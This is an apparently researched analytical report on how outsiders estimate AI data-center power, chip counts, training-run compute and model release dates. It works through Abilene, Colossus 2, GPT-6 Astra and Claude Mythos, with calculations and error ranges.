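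Contracts with a neighboring power plant give more information about a particular site, though regulators can change them. Amazon bought a campus beside Talen's Susquehanna nuclear plant, but FERC rejected Talen's request to send it more power directly. Under the restructured deal, Amazon pays for delivery like any other customer. In Texas, regulators approved CyrusOne's 760 MW data-center campus beside a gas plant in Freestone County on condition that it can reduce its use or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of a call from ERCOT. An estimator can count the planned 760 MW but should not assume the computers will always have it.

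### Air permits for backup generators

Most data centers have diesel generators for power cuts. Because the generators pollute, the owner normally needs an air permit, and the permit documents list how many there are and how large each one is:

Backup capacity = number of generators × capacity per generator

Owners have often sized this capacity to carry the whole data center at its peak, in which case it gives a direct estimate of facility power. The application can also include other useful details, such as the blueprints in the one for Abilene's first two buildings.

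The estimate fails when the owner does not back up everything, which Epoch AI finds increasingly common at the largest AI sites. Unlike a bank's computers, a training run can stop during an outage and resume from progress it saves at regular intervals, so the owner may back up only the network, storage, cooling and computers that serve customers. The Freestone rule is another reason to limit backup, because a campus that switches to backup during an emergency needs generators for its full 760 MW, while one that shuts down its chips needs far fewer. Regulators set the same 30-minute rule for two Crusoe data centers in Armstrong County, Texas, and one of them must be able to shed its entire load.

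For a large AI campus, the generator total works better as a rough lower bound than as an estimate, though spare generators inflate it. The permit also describes only what the owner planned when it applied. A recent satellite image can show how many of the planned generators are installed.

### Gas plants on site

Developers who don't want to wait for the grid can generate their own electricity, and gas turbines or engines also need an air permit. In November 2026 Texas gave VoltaGrid, a power company, a permit for 620 gas engines totaling 2,582 MW. They will supply Stargate Frontier, a campus in Shackelford County that Vantage Data Centers is building for OpenAI. Cleanview's *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* reported that VoltaGrid's earlier permit covered 210 engines and 709 MW.

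Cleanview, which sells data on energy projects, estimated that the earlier permit covered less than half of the campus's needs, which puts those needs above about 1.4 GW. The new permit may exceed them by a wide margin, since a plant that replaces the grid needs spare engines for maintenance and breakdowns. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 1.4 GW of facility power means 1 GW of IT power. Treating all 2,582 MW of the new permit as facility power would give 1.8 GW of IT power, and using the old permit would give 0.5 GW.

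The case also shows how easily a permit search can miss a plant or count it twice. A search for OpenAI's name might not find the plant, because VoltaGrid is the applicant. The two permits overlap, so the new one adds only 1.9 GW to the state's total. Construction was well under way before the larger permit arrived, so an estimator who waited for it would have learned of the campus late.

Data centers in Texas now have permits for about 26 GW of on-site gas, more than four times the 5.9 GW of large customers running in April. Much of that capacity may never be built. One commenter on Cleanview's article claims that data centers with on-site gas can register as private networks and so stay out of ERCOT's forecasts. If that is right, the forecasts could omit some data centers that do get built, in addition to counting many that don't.

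At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI put the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, and the gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. An estimator who looked only at Tennessee's air permits or at images of the data center would think the site depended on the local utility. The Mississippi permit lists the number and size of the turbines SpaceXAI is allowed to run, and images of the plant show how many have arrived.

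Analysts can then compare those figures with the estimate for the data center. Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2 is 1,246 MW of IT power. With its default peak PUE of 1.4, the site would need about 1,740 MW at full load. If the turbines in the images and the utility supply together provide much less than that, some of the chips are probably idle or the IT estimate is too high. The comparison should use the turbines that are running, which may not match the permit. The satellite study of nitrogen oxides found pollution far above what the permit implied. The cause could be more turbines, longer running hours or weaker pollution controls than the permit assumed, and only the first two would produce more electricity.

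### Reconciling the estimates for Abilene

At Abilene, the planned completion dates in building permits and state filings have been right for some buildings and too early for others. A state filing gave December 24, 2025 for the fit-out of Building 2, and images from mid-January fit that date. Buildings 3 and 4 were due in March 2026, but Crusoe indicated in June that they were still not online, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (2026). Epoch AI had estimated, partly from how long Building 1 took, that they started up around May 23. If Crusoe's June statement was current, that estimate was also too early. Oracle had delivered six buildings by September 10.

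Epoch AI compared six sources, which put facility power per building at 139 to 190 MW. Some were direct reports of capacity, and others came from its models of cooling equipment and chips. It chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. The midpoint of the range is about 165 MW, 12% higher, so the choice of source affects the estimate.

Before these sources can be compared, they must measure the same thing. On April 22, 2026, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational in Abilene, when two buildings were running. If that were facility power, each building would use 100 MW, far below all six estimates. The figure fits IT power, since two buildings at 103 MW each would use 206 MW. Oracle's September figure of 618 MW for six buildings, also 103 MW each, confirms this reading.

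Each source can be wrong in a different way. A permit can be out of date. The cooling model describes equipment that is actually on site, but its estimates have wide error bars. A reading of 190 MW, for example, would be 1.29 times the chosen 147 MW, which is within the model's usual factor of 1.4. A known chip count is a safer basis. Sources that repeat the same company statement should count as one. Oracle's 103 MW matches a figure Crusoe reported earlier, but the two companies work on the same project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between Oracle and a satellite image.

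Abilene's two substations, one of 200 MW and one of 1 GW, provide a partial check on the estimate of 147 MW per building. Together they could supply a similar 150 MW to each of the eight buildings, though utilities build substations in round sizes and often with spare capacity. Epoch AI wrote that the 200 MW substation was enough for the first two buildings, but at 147 MW each they would need 294 MW at peak. On-site gas turbines could have supplied the difference, and five were in place by September 2025. The buildings may also have been running below full load.

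Our own arithmetic converts one building from facility power to chips, using the peak PUE of 1.4 and the 2.09 kW of IT power per B200 given earlier:

IT power = 147 MW ÷ 1.4 = 105 MW

Chips = 105,000 kW ÷ 2.09 kW = about 50,000

Oracle's figure of 103 MW gives about 49,000 chips. The lowest of the six estimates, 139 MW, gives 47,500, and the highest, 190 MW, gives 65,000. Any B300s in the building would lower the count somewhat, because each draws more power than a B200.

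The result also shows that "50,000 GB200s" in a building must mean 50,000 individual GPUs, or about 127,000 H100e. If they were superchips with two GPUs each, the building would hold 100,000 GPUs and need 209 MW for its IT equipment alone, more than the highest estimate for the whole facility. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, which would have taken up at least two of the eight buildings.

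## Estimating the size of a single training run

A site's chip count is one of the four numbers that estimators multiply to get the size of a training run:

Training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds of training

No chip works at its peak speed for a whole run, because it spends part of the time waiting for data from its own memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how the institute fills in its database of models, puts typical utilization at 30% to 50% for large runs spread over many chips. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI reported that one large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days. The V100 was an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of 1.25e14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. At an assumed utilization of 30%:

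2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25e14 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1e21 FLOP

Frontier developers now rarely publish that much. Outsiders can often work out how many chips a site has and of what type, and the chipmaker's data sheet gives the peak speed. They can't see how long the run lasted, what utilization it reached, whether the chips used 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, or how many of the site's chips took part. Because the formula multiplies its inputs, doubling the assumed length of a run doubles its estimated size.

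### Counting the operations

If a developer publishes the size of its model and the amount of training data, estimators can ignore the hardware and use another formula:

Training FLOP = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice that, or 4 FLOP, for a total of about 6 FLOP per parameter per token. If the developer trains on the same data more than once, its tokens count once for each pass. Epoch AI prefers this approach when it knows the parameter and token counts, because the method doesn't require guessing utilization.

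The formula counts only active parameters because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has about 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active, and Meta was training it on at least 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.2e25 FLOP, which is the figure in Epoch AI's list of the largest models. Using all 2 trillion parameters would give 3.6e26, about seven times too much.

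The technical report for DeepSeek-V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, gives enough detail to use both methods. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. Counting operations gives an estimate of 3.3e24 FLOP for pre-training.

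DeepSeek also reported that pre-training took about 2.66 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That works out to 54 days. At the H100's peak 8-bit speed, the same chips could have done 1.9e25 FLOP in that time, so DeepSeek used only about 17% of the peak. Utilization was 35% of the 16-bit peak, which is half as high.

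DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic in 8 bits, so neither the 8-bit nor the 16-bit peak is exactly the right comparison. But an analyst who multiplied the 8-bit peak by a typical utilization of 40% would have estimated the run at 7.6e24 FLOP, more than twice its true size. The usual utilization range of 30% to 50% probably comes mostly from runs that used 16-bit numbers, so estimators should be careful about applying it to 8-bit speeds.

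The operation count usually can't be calculated for the newest models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives no parameter count and only a lower bound of 10 trillion on the number of text tokens. If Astra had 1 trillion active parameters, one pass through 10 trillion tokens would take 6e25 FLOP. The hardware suggests a run many times larger, so this is a very loose lower bound.

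### The Astra run

OpenAI has disclosed Astra's approximate chip count and where it trained the model, but not how long the training took. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said the company was not discussing internal details or architecture. The body of OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, has dozens of test scores but no chip count, run length or FLOP figure. According to the training summary, Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, so an estimator doesn't need to add the compute that went into an older base model.

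Two sources give the missing duration, but neither shows where its figures come from. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reports that the training lasted 90 to 120 days. The *GPT 6* tracker puts the start at about January 2026 and the end of pre-training at about July, or roughly six months. These figures aren't disclosures, but they suggest what length people in the field find believable.

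Past runs are a better guide to the range. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* found that frontier runs had been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, which would take them to a full year around 2029. It argues that runs much longer than a year are unlikely, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer does better to wait and start later. An earlier study it cites puts the limit at six months in its most aggressive scenario. We can therefore take 60 days, slightly longer than DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, as the short case and 180 days as the long one.

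The rest is our own arithmetic, not OpenAI's. We assume exactly 100,000 Nvidia B200s, each with a peak 8-bit speed of 5.0e15 FLOP/s. Together they could do 5.0e20 FLOP/s, or 4.3e25 FLOP a day at full speed.

| Length of pre-training | 30% utilization | 40% utilization | 50% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 7.8e26 | 1.0e27 | 1.3e27 |
| 100 days | 1.3e27 | 1.7e27 | 2.2e27 |
| 180 days | 2.3e27 | 3.1e27 | 3.9e27 |

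The estimates range from 7.8e26 to 3.9e27 FLOP, a factor of five. Most of that spread comes from the length of the run, which varies by a factor of 3, while utilization varies by a factor of 1.7. The middle estimate of 1.7e27 FLOP is nearly four times Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6e26 for xAI's Grok-3.

Utilization could be lower than in any column of the table. If OpenAI achieved only DeepSeek's 17% of the 8-bit peak, a 100-day run would come to 7.4e26. That figure is probably too pessimistic for Astra, because DeepSeek's chips had slower connections than Abilene's. The chip count could be too low, since "more than 100,000" is a minimum. If a third building ran from the start, every number in the table would rise by half.

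The table also leaves out post-training, the training that follows pre-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that the company had used the 100,000 GPUs for pre-training, according to *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. OpenAI hasn't said how much compute it used for post-training. If it used half as much as for pre-training, the middle estimate would rise to 2.6e27.

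Axios reported that other models also played a significant part in supervising Astra's training. Running those models takes compute too, but estimates of the final run normally leave it out because it is inference. Two analysts who agree on the facts could therefore give different figures for the compute used to make Astra, depending on whether they include this inference.

Counting the days from the start of training to a model's release can also overstate training time, because training may pause. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused training for two weeks, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The *GPT 6* tracker describes this as a pause in Astra's reinforcement learning from August 14 to August 28. If so, the pause doesn't change the pre-training estimate, but the count of days would include two weeks when reinforcement learning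 had stopped.

### How 100,000 chips became 100,000 racks

Mistaking the unit of hardware can cause a far larger error than any of these. Jensen Huang put the number 100,000 directly before the name of a 72-GPU system, and PC Gamer read it as a count of racks, although its own headline referred to 100,000 GPUs. The same article describes 400,000 GPUs as quadruple the Astra hardware, which makes sense only if the Astra figure also counts GPUs.

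Infobae distinguished GPUs from racks when it estimated the power needed for the 400,000 GPUs that Huang expects for the next model. It divided them by 72 to get about 5,556 racks, multiplied by 140 kW per rack, and added 50% for cooling and other overheads, which came to about 1.2 GW. The same calculation is a quick check against mistaking 100,000 GPUs for 100,000 racks, which would draw 14 GW before cooling, about 17 times the IT power of all eight buildings at Abilene. That mistake would have raised the middle estimate for Astra from 1.7e27 to 1.2e29 FLOP.

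### Claude Mythos: starting from power

Anthropic has given no chip count for Claude Mythos, a frontier model it previewed in the spring of 2026, so outside estimates have to start further back. A commenter on an AI forum assumed that each leading developer had 1 to 2 GW in late 2025 for all its work, and that Anthropic devoted 300 MW of this to pre-training Mythos. That would power about 300,000 Trainium2 chips or 200,000 H100s. Either set of chips has a peak speed of about 4e20 FLOP/s. Three months is about 7.9 million seconds, so at 40% utilization:

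4e20 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.9e6 seconds = 1.3e27 FLOP

The conversion from power to speed is sound. At the 754 H100e per megawatt that Epoch AI uses for Trainium2, 300 MW gives 4.5e20 FLOP/s, about 10% more than the commenter's figure. The 300 MW is a guess. It would be about a fifth of the 1.4 GW that OpenAI attributed to Anthropic and would fit in half of Amazon's Indiana campus. With 150 MW, the estimate for the training run falls to about 6e26 FLOP, and with 600 MW it rises to 2.5e27.

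With the same 90 days and 40% utilization, Astra would come to 1.6e27. The two estimates differ by much less than the uncertainty in either, so they can't show which developer's training run was larger. The Astra estimate is better supported because OpenAI has disclosed a number of chips.

The commenter also approached the question through the size of the model. There is a theory that a given amount of training compute has a best split between model size and data, and the commenter put it at roughly 120 tokens for each active parameter. If N is the number of active parameters, the operation count becomes:

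6 × N × 120N = 720N²

Setting this equal to 1e27 gives N = 1.2 trillion. The commenter thought Mythos could be about that size, but that Anthropic might have stopped at 800 billion parameters to make the model cheaper to run. At the same ratio of data to parameters, training an 800-billion-parameter model would take only 4.6e26 FLOP.

Others in the discussion questioned the assumed sparsity, the proportion of a model's parameters that are active. The commenter's sizes implied about one in eight, but many of the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have one in 20 or fewer. Because the formula squares the number of active parameters, N, a model with 8 trillion total parameters would imply 7.2e26 FLOP at one in eight (1 trillion active) but only 1.2e26 at one in 20 (400 billion active). A sparser model may also need more data per active parameter, so the real gap could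 be smaller, but the calculation is too sensitive to sparsity, which is undisclosed, to confirm the estimate from power.

### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Outsiders who know neither a model's training hardware nor its size can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. Epoch AI did this for several models in its list, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, which it estimated at 3.8e25 FLOP. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute it knew. It then used each curve to estimate a model's unknown compute from its score, and took the median of these estimates.

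Better algorithms let a newer model reach the same score with less compute, so the curve has to be based on models of similar efficiency. Epoch AI used only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It also left out Gemini 2.0 Pro, which Google released later than the others, because the curve would probably have overestimated its compute.

Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the compute of one known model at a time and estimating it from the rest. On average the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The method estimated 3.4e24 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen-2, close to the true figure of 3.0e24, but 4.6e24 for DeepSeek-V2, where the true figure was 1.0e24. DeepSeek-V2 was probably more efficient than the models used to fit the curve, so it reached its scores with less compute than the curve predicted.

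Researchers can't use compute estimates inferred from benchmark scores to study how compute affects those scores. Suppose an analyst reads GPT-4o's compute off a curve fitted to other models, adds GPT-4o to the data, and fits the curve again. The new point will lie close to the old curve because its compute was estimated from that curve. Adding ten such models would make the relationship look well supported, though it would still depend on the few original models, and any forecast from the data would repeat the same assumption. Epoch AI advises analysts to exclude such estimates from studies of benchmarks and compute, and labels each entry with its estimation method so that they can.

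The method doesn't work for Astra. Epoch AI doesn't apply it to reasoning models, which do extra computation while answering, because their scores depend on that computation as well as on training. Astra's scores are also too close to the maximum. It scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. On the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve, a one-point difference in score near 98% changes the logarithm of the implied compute about 13 times as much as it does near 50%. A score of 100% fits any amount of compute above some minimum.

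### Why a developer's fleet is too large

An estimator with no information about a run might start from the developer's whole fleet. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 would do 1.2e28 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilization. That is seven times the middle estimate for Astra, and OpenAI has added many chips since.

Inference and experiments take up most of the fleet. Before a developer commits 100,000 chips to one design for months, its researchers test many smaller ones. Epoch AI's September 2025 article on the size of GPT-5's training run estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Even at $3 an hour per H100e, a high price for that year, that would rent about 190,000 H100e all year. At 40% of their 16-bit peak, those chips could do 2.4e27 FLOP, more than 60 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4o.

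The estimate for GPT-4o comes from benchmarks, so it could easily be too low. Even if the true figure were five times the estimate, GPT-4o would account for only about 8% of that compute. Other final runs, including part of GPT-4.5's, used some of the rest, and experiments probably use chips less efficiently than large runs do. These corrections explain only part of the gap, which fits Epoch AI's finding that most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments that year.

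The same seems to be true of Astra. Running 100,000 B200s for 100 days takes 240 million chip-hours. OpenAI's 2025 cloud bill implies a price of $1.70 per H100e-hour, or about $4.30 per B200-hour, which puts the cost of the run at about $1 billion. That is 2% of the $50 billion that Brockman expected OpenAI to spend on compute in 2026. Infobae estimates $500 million to $1 billion, using a price of $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour and a run length for which it gives no source.

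A developer may also train several large models at once. Elon Musk said in spring 2026 that xAI was training one model with 6 trillion parameters and another with 10 trillion at Colossus 2. Attributing all of that site's chips to either model would have overstated the size of its training run, even if the chip count were exact.

DeepSeek-V3's final training run used 2,048 chips, a small share of those available to the company. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Hopper chips of several kinds, so the run used around 4% of them. DeepSeek reported that training cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments, but many people compared that figure with American companies' total budgets. Conversely, an outsider who assumed that all 50,000 chips had trained V3 for the same 54 days would have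 overstated the run's compute by a factor of about 24.

### Why the largest site can be too small

A developer's largest data center is not a reliable upper limit for one run, because training can be split across sites. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters. Nvidia has also trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart, as a test.

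The usual way to split a training run across sites is data parallelism. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes part of each batch of data. It calculates an adjustment to the parameters and exchanges it with the other sites. All the copies then apply the same combined adjustment before the next batch. The sites need a fast connection because every exchange involves about as many numbers as the model has parameters.

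Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works through an extreme case with 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km fiber network. The sites draw 10 GW in total and train a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which 4 trillion are active, on 2,000 trillion tokens. Their 3.7 million GPUs have a combined peak of 2e22 FLOP/s, so 100 days at 30% utilization gives about 5e28 FLOP. Calculating from the active parameters and tokens instead gives 4.8e28 FLOP.

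A run of that size needs about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds over 100 days. Sending 72 trillion 16-bit numbers over a link that carries 6 quadrillion bits per second takes about 0.19 seconds, and the signal takes another 0.024 seconds to cross the network. The exchange therefore takes less than 5% as long as the computing, and part of it can overlap with the next batch. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

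This calculation is theoretical, and no one has trained at that scale across so many sites. Epoch AI itself expects developers to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, because long links make a run more complicated and add ways for it to fail. But the calculation does show that distance is not a firm barrier, so an estimator shouldn't rule out a run just because it wouldn't fit at one site. Microsoft has said it wants to link its large AI data centers in different regions for training, so its sites are the most obvious ones to consider together.

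OpenAI's statements indicate that Astra was pre-trained at Abilene, which had enough chips on its own. Post-training is easier to spread across sites, because much of reinforcement learning consists of running many copies of the model on separate tasks. OpenAI could have done some of it elsewhere, in which case the number of chips at Abilene would be a poor guide to the total compute used for training.

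### How wide the error bands are

Epoch AI gives each estimate in its database one of three labels, and each label stands for a 90% interval:

| Label | Interval around the estimate | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times either way | Only utilization is unknown |
| Likely | 10 times either way | The number format or another important detail is unknown |
| Speculative | 31 times either way | Both the hardware and the duration are guesses |

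Not knowing the utilization adds little error on its own, because 30% and 50% differ by less than a factor of two. Other missing details can add more. MedBERT, a small medical model, was trained for a week on a single V100, but its developers reported neither the number format nor whether they had used the chip's fastest circuits, which could change the estimate by a factor of four. The guide gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because its chip count and training duration came from secondhand reports.

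Under these rules Astra would probably count as "likely", since OpenAI has disclosed the chips but not the duration or number format. A factor of ten either way around 1.7e27 gives a range from 1.7e26 to 1.7e28, and we can rule out both ends. Reaching 1.7e28 would take 100,000 B200s more than a year at full peak speed, but Abilene has had that many only since December 2025. A total of 1.7e26 would mean that OpenAI finished its largest run yet in about two weeks. A 60-day pre-training run at DeepSeek's utilization comes to about 4.4e26, and the long case in the table comes to 3.9e27. A range of 4e26 to 4e27 is therefore wide enough for pre-training, unless OpenAI used far more than 100,000 chips.

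Developers occasionally disclose enough to test an outside estimate. After Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, published an article about Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, Anthropic contacted him to say that the model would not count as a 1e26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Mollick, quoted in Willison 2025). That ruled out any estimate well above 1e26. Epoch AI lists the model at 3.4e25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1e25 to 1.0e26, but it derived those numbers from Anthropic's remark, so they don't independently confirm it.

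The previous model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, offers a fairer test. Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate its training compute at 3.6e25 FLOP, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately said that it cost "a few $10M's" to train. At $2 per H100-hour, $30 million pays for 15 million hours. At 40% utilization, that is 2.1e25 FLOP based on the H100's peak 16-bit speed or 4.3e25 based on its peak 8-bit speed, and the benchmark estimate falls between the two. But "a few $10M's" could mean $20 million to $50 million, which widens the range to between 1.4e25 and 7.1e25 FLOP. The remark is precise enough to reveal a tenfold error in the benchmark estimate, but not a twofold one.

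## Estimating when a run took place and when its model will appear

Dating a run more accurately improves the estimate of its size and helps a forecaster judge when the model will be released. The order of events is much the same at every developer. A cluster starts up, and the developer pre-trains a model on it, then post-trains, tests and releases the model. Outsiders can usually date the start-up from satellite images and filings, and the release from the launch post. For the stages in between, they depend on scattered remarks by the company and its staff.

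### From a running cluster to a finished model

A run can't start at full size until the cluster is large enough. Oracle began delivering Nvidia's racks to Abilene in June 2025, and on July 22 OpenAI said it had recently begun early training and inference work there. Epoch AI thinks the first building was fully running around September 26 and the second around December 24. Small jobs therefore started about two months before the first building was fully running, but a run on 100,000 GPUs couldn't start until both buildings were.

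According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is one of the users of Microsoft's campus in Fayetteville, Georgia, which held about 370,000 H100e by October 14, 2025. If OpenAI had not named Abilene as the site of the Astra run, an estimator would have had to allow for the run starting there ten weeks earlier.

Astra's run probably started later than December, because OpenAI also trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene. On April 2, 2026, Greg Brockman described GPT-5.5, under its code name Spud, as "a new pre-train", and its pre-training probably ended in March. If it used much of the site until then, Astra could not have had 100,000 GPUs there in January, when some outside timelines say its run started. The third and fourth buildings could not have made up the difference, because Oracle still put the running capacity at 200 MW on April 22. A start in March or early April would leave three to four months before July,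 the usual guess for the end of Astra's pre-training. This inference fails if OpenAI did most of GPT-5.5's pre-training elsewhere or finished it sooner.

Outages can also lengthen a run. Cleanview, citing The Information, reports that power and cooling problems took Abilene offline for days at a time during its first winter.

Developers use a model before they release it, often while they are still training and testing it. On August 1, 2026, OpenAI credited an internal version of Astra with new mathematical results. In late August a researcher told Time that Astra could take an experimental idea, write it into OpenAI's code, run the experiment and return the results. The Information reported that OpenAI had also shown Astra to policymakers in Washington around the start of August, and customers had a preview later that month.

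The table gives the earliest firm evidence for five models and the time from there to release.

| Model | Evidence before release | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI finished training in August 2022 | March 14, 2023 | 195–225 days |
| Grok-3 | Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100s on September 2, 2024 (Epoch AI) | February 17, 2025 | 168 days |
| Claude Mythos | Anthropic had an early version in-house on February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 (partners); June 9 (public) | 42 days; 105 days |
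| GPT-5.5 | Brockman described the new base model on April 2, 2026 | April 23, 2026 | 21 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Second Abilene building running by about December 24, 2025 (Epoch AI) | September 3, 2026 | 253 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI reported results from an internal version on August 1, 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 33 days |

The gaps that start from hardware, 168 and 253 days, cover all of training and testing. The others start from a model that already existed and range from three weeks to seven months. GPT-5.5's 21-day gap is a minimum, because its pre-training may have ended weeks before Brockman spoke.

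The estimated start date for Grok-3's training depends on what counts as a running cluster. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that Colossus 1 came online in July 2024, after xAI spent 122 days installing 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI counts 25,000 H100s on August 11 and 100,000 three weeks later. It dates the doubling to 200,000 to February 17, 2025, the day Grok-3 launched. That date probably comes from the launch announcement, so some of the extra chips may have been running earlier and been used for the model.

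It is hard to decide what counts as the release of Mythos. In April Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners and about 40 other organizations, and said it did not plan to make that version generally available. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with extra safeguards, and gave Mythos 5 to selected partners. Anthropic described Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as configurations of "a new large language model". If Anthropic did substantial further training between February and June, the 105 days include training as well as testing.

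These gaps give a rough way to forecast a release:

Release date = date the cluster is ready + wait before the run + pre-training + post-training and testing

A forecaster who tried this for Astra when Abilene's second building opened on December 24, 2025 would have had a wide range. Pre-training could have started at once, or up to 90 days later if other work occupied the chips. It could then have taken 60 to 180 days, the range used earlier for the Astra run, and the last stage 21 to 195 days. Astra would therefore appear between mid-March 2026 and early April 2027. By August 1 the forecaster knew from a remark that a working version existed, and could add the gaps of 21 to 105 days for GPT-5.5 and Mythos. That gives August 22 to November 14, and OpenAI released the model on September 3. The remark narrowed the forecast far more than a better date for the building could have.

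Government review may lengthen the shortest gaps. A US executive order asks developers to submit frontier models at least 30 days before release, and The Information reported that OpenAI intended Astra to be the first model to go through the new process.

### How long a site takes to build

To forecast models more than a year away, an estimator has to start from data center construction. Developers could once rent the few chips they needed, but larger runs now require new buildings. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that this is lengthening the time from planning a model to deploying it.

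New Carlisle and Abilene each took about 16 months from land clearing to a first running building, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* and its page on Abilene. Colossus 2 took less than eight months, but xAI started with an existing building. Meta also saves time at its campus in New Albany, Ohio, by housing AI servers in tent-like structures that crews can put up in months, according to Techstrong IT's *Meta turns to tent-based data centers to boost AI buildout*.

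Build times are comparable only if they start from the same event. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates the start of construction at New Carlisle to September 2024 and says seven buildings were running within seven months. Epoch AI starts from land clearing in February 2024 and has seven buildings running in June 2025, 16 months later. Starting from a public announcement makes the time longer still. The developer QTS announced the Fayetteville project in August 2022, and Microsoft's AI data center there opened in November 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (2025).

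The date a building starts running is often an estimate too. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts running 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling or power equipment is missing. In June 2026 it expected New Carlisle's Buildings 17 and 18 to start on June 21, about five months after their roofs were finished. An image from June 3 showed crews still installing generators and cooling, so Epoch AI moved the estimate four months later, to October 19.

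The dates for Abilene have also moved later. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on April 17, counted four buildings as already running. Five days later, Oracle's remark implied that only two were. Epoch AI then moved Buildings 3 and 4 to May 23, but its November 1 date for the last two buildings still assumes that Building 3 started in April. Building 8 looked about the same in late March as Building 3 had in late September. If Building 3 started on May 23, this comparison puts Building 8 at around November 18, or later if Building 3 did not start until June.

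### Testing a forecast of five gigawatt sites

In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast that five American sites would reach 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. The largest site in its September 2026 ranking, Colossus 2, had about 946 MW, but that ranking is by IT power, so it doesn't show that the forecasts failed. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) mistakenly described Epoch AI's chart of these forecasts as showing when each site would reach 1 GW of IT power.

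The table converts IT power to facility power with a peak PUE of 1.2 for New Carlisle and 1.4 for Colossus 2. For Abilene it uses Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW per building. For the other two sites it uses the PUE range of 1.2 to 1.5 that Epoch AI gives for its database.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | IT power, end of September 2026 | Facility power | Reached 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 910 MW | 1,092 MW | About March 23 |
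| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 946 MW | 1,324 MW | Between April 6 and June 15 |
| Fayetteville | March 2026, "borderline" | 636 MW | 763–954 MW | No |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | 471 MW | 565–707 MW | Not by September |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 618 MW | 882 MW | About November |

Two of the five sites reached 1 GW by July, both later than forecast. Abilene followed about four months late. The PUE assumptions hardly affect these results. At a peak PUE of 1.2, Colossus 2 would still have 1,135 MW of facility power, and an air permit for New Carlisle's expansion implies a PUE of about 1.19.

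The other two forecasts went wrong in different ways. Fayetteville opened roughly on schedule but was smaller than expected, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* lists no further expansion. For Prometheus, the New Albany campus, Epoch AI estimated in June that it would have 760,000 H100e in late May. By October, Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* had cut that to 536,000 H100e, with 471 MW. At the end of November the figure was 770,000, with 676 MW. The 676 MW corresponds to 811 to 1,014 MW of facility power, so Prometheus may only just have reached 1 GW, if it has at all.

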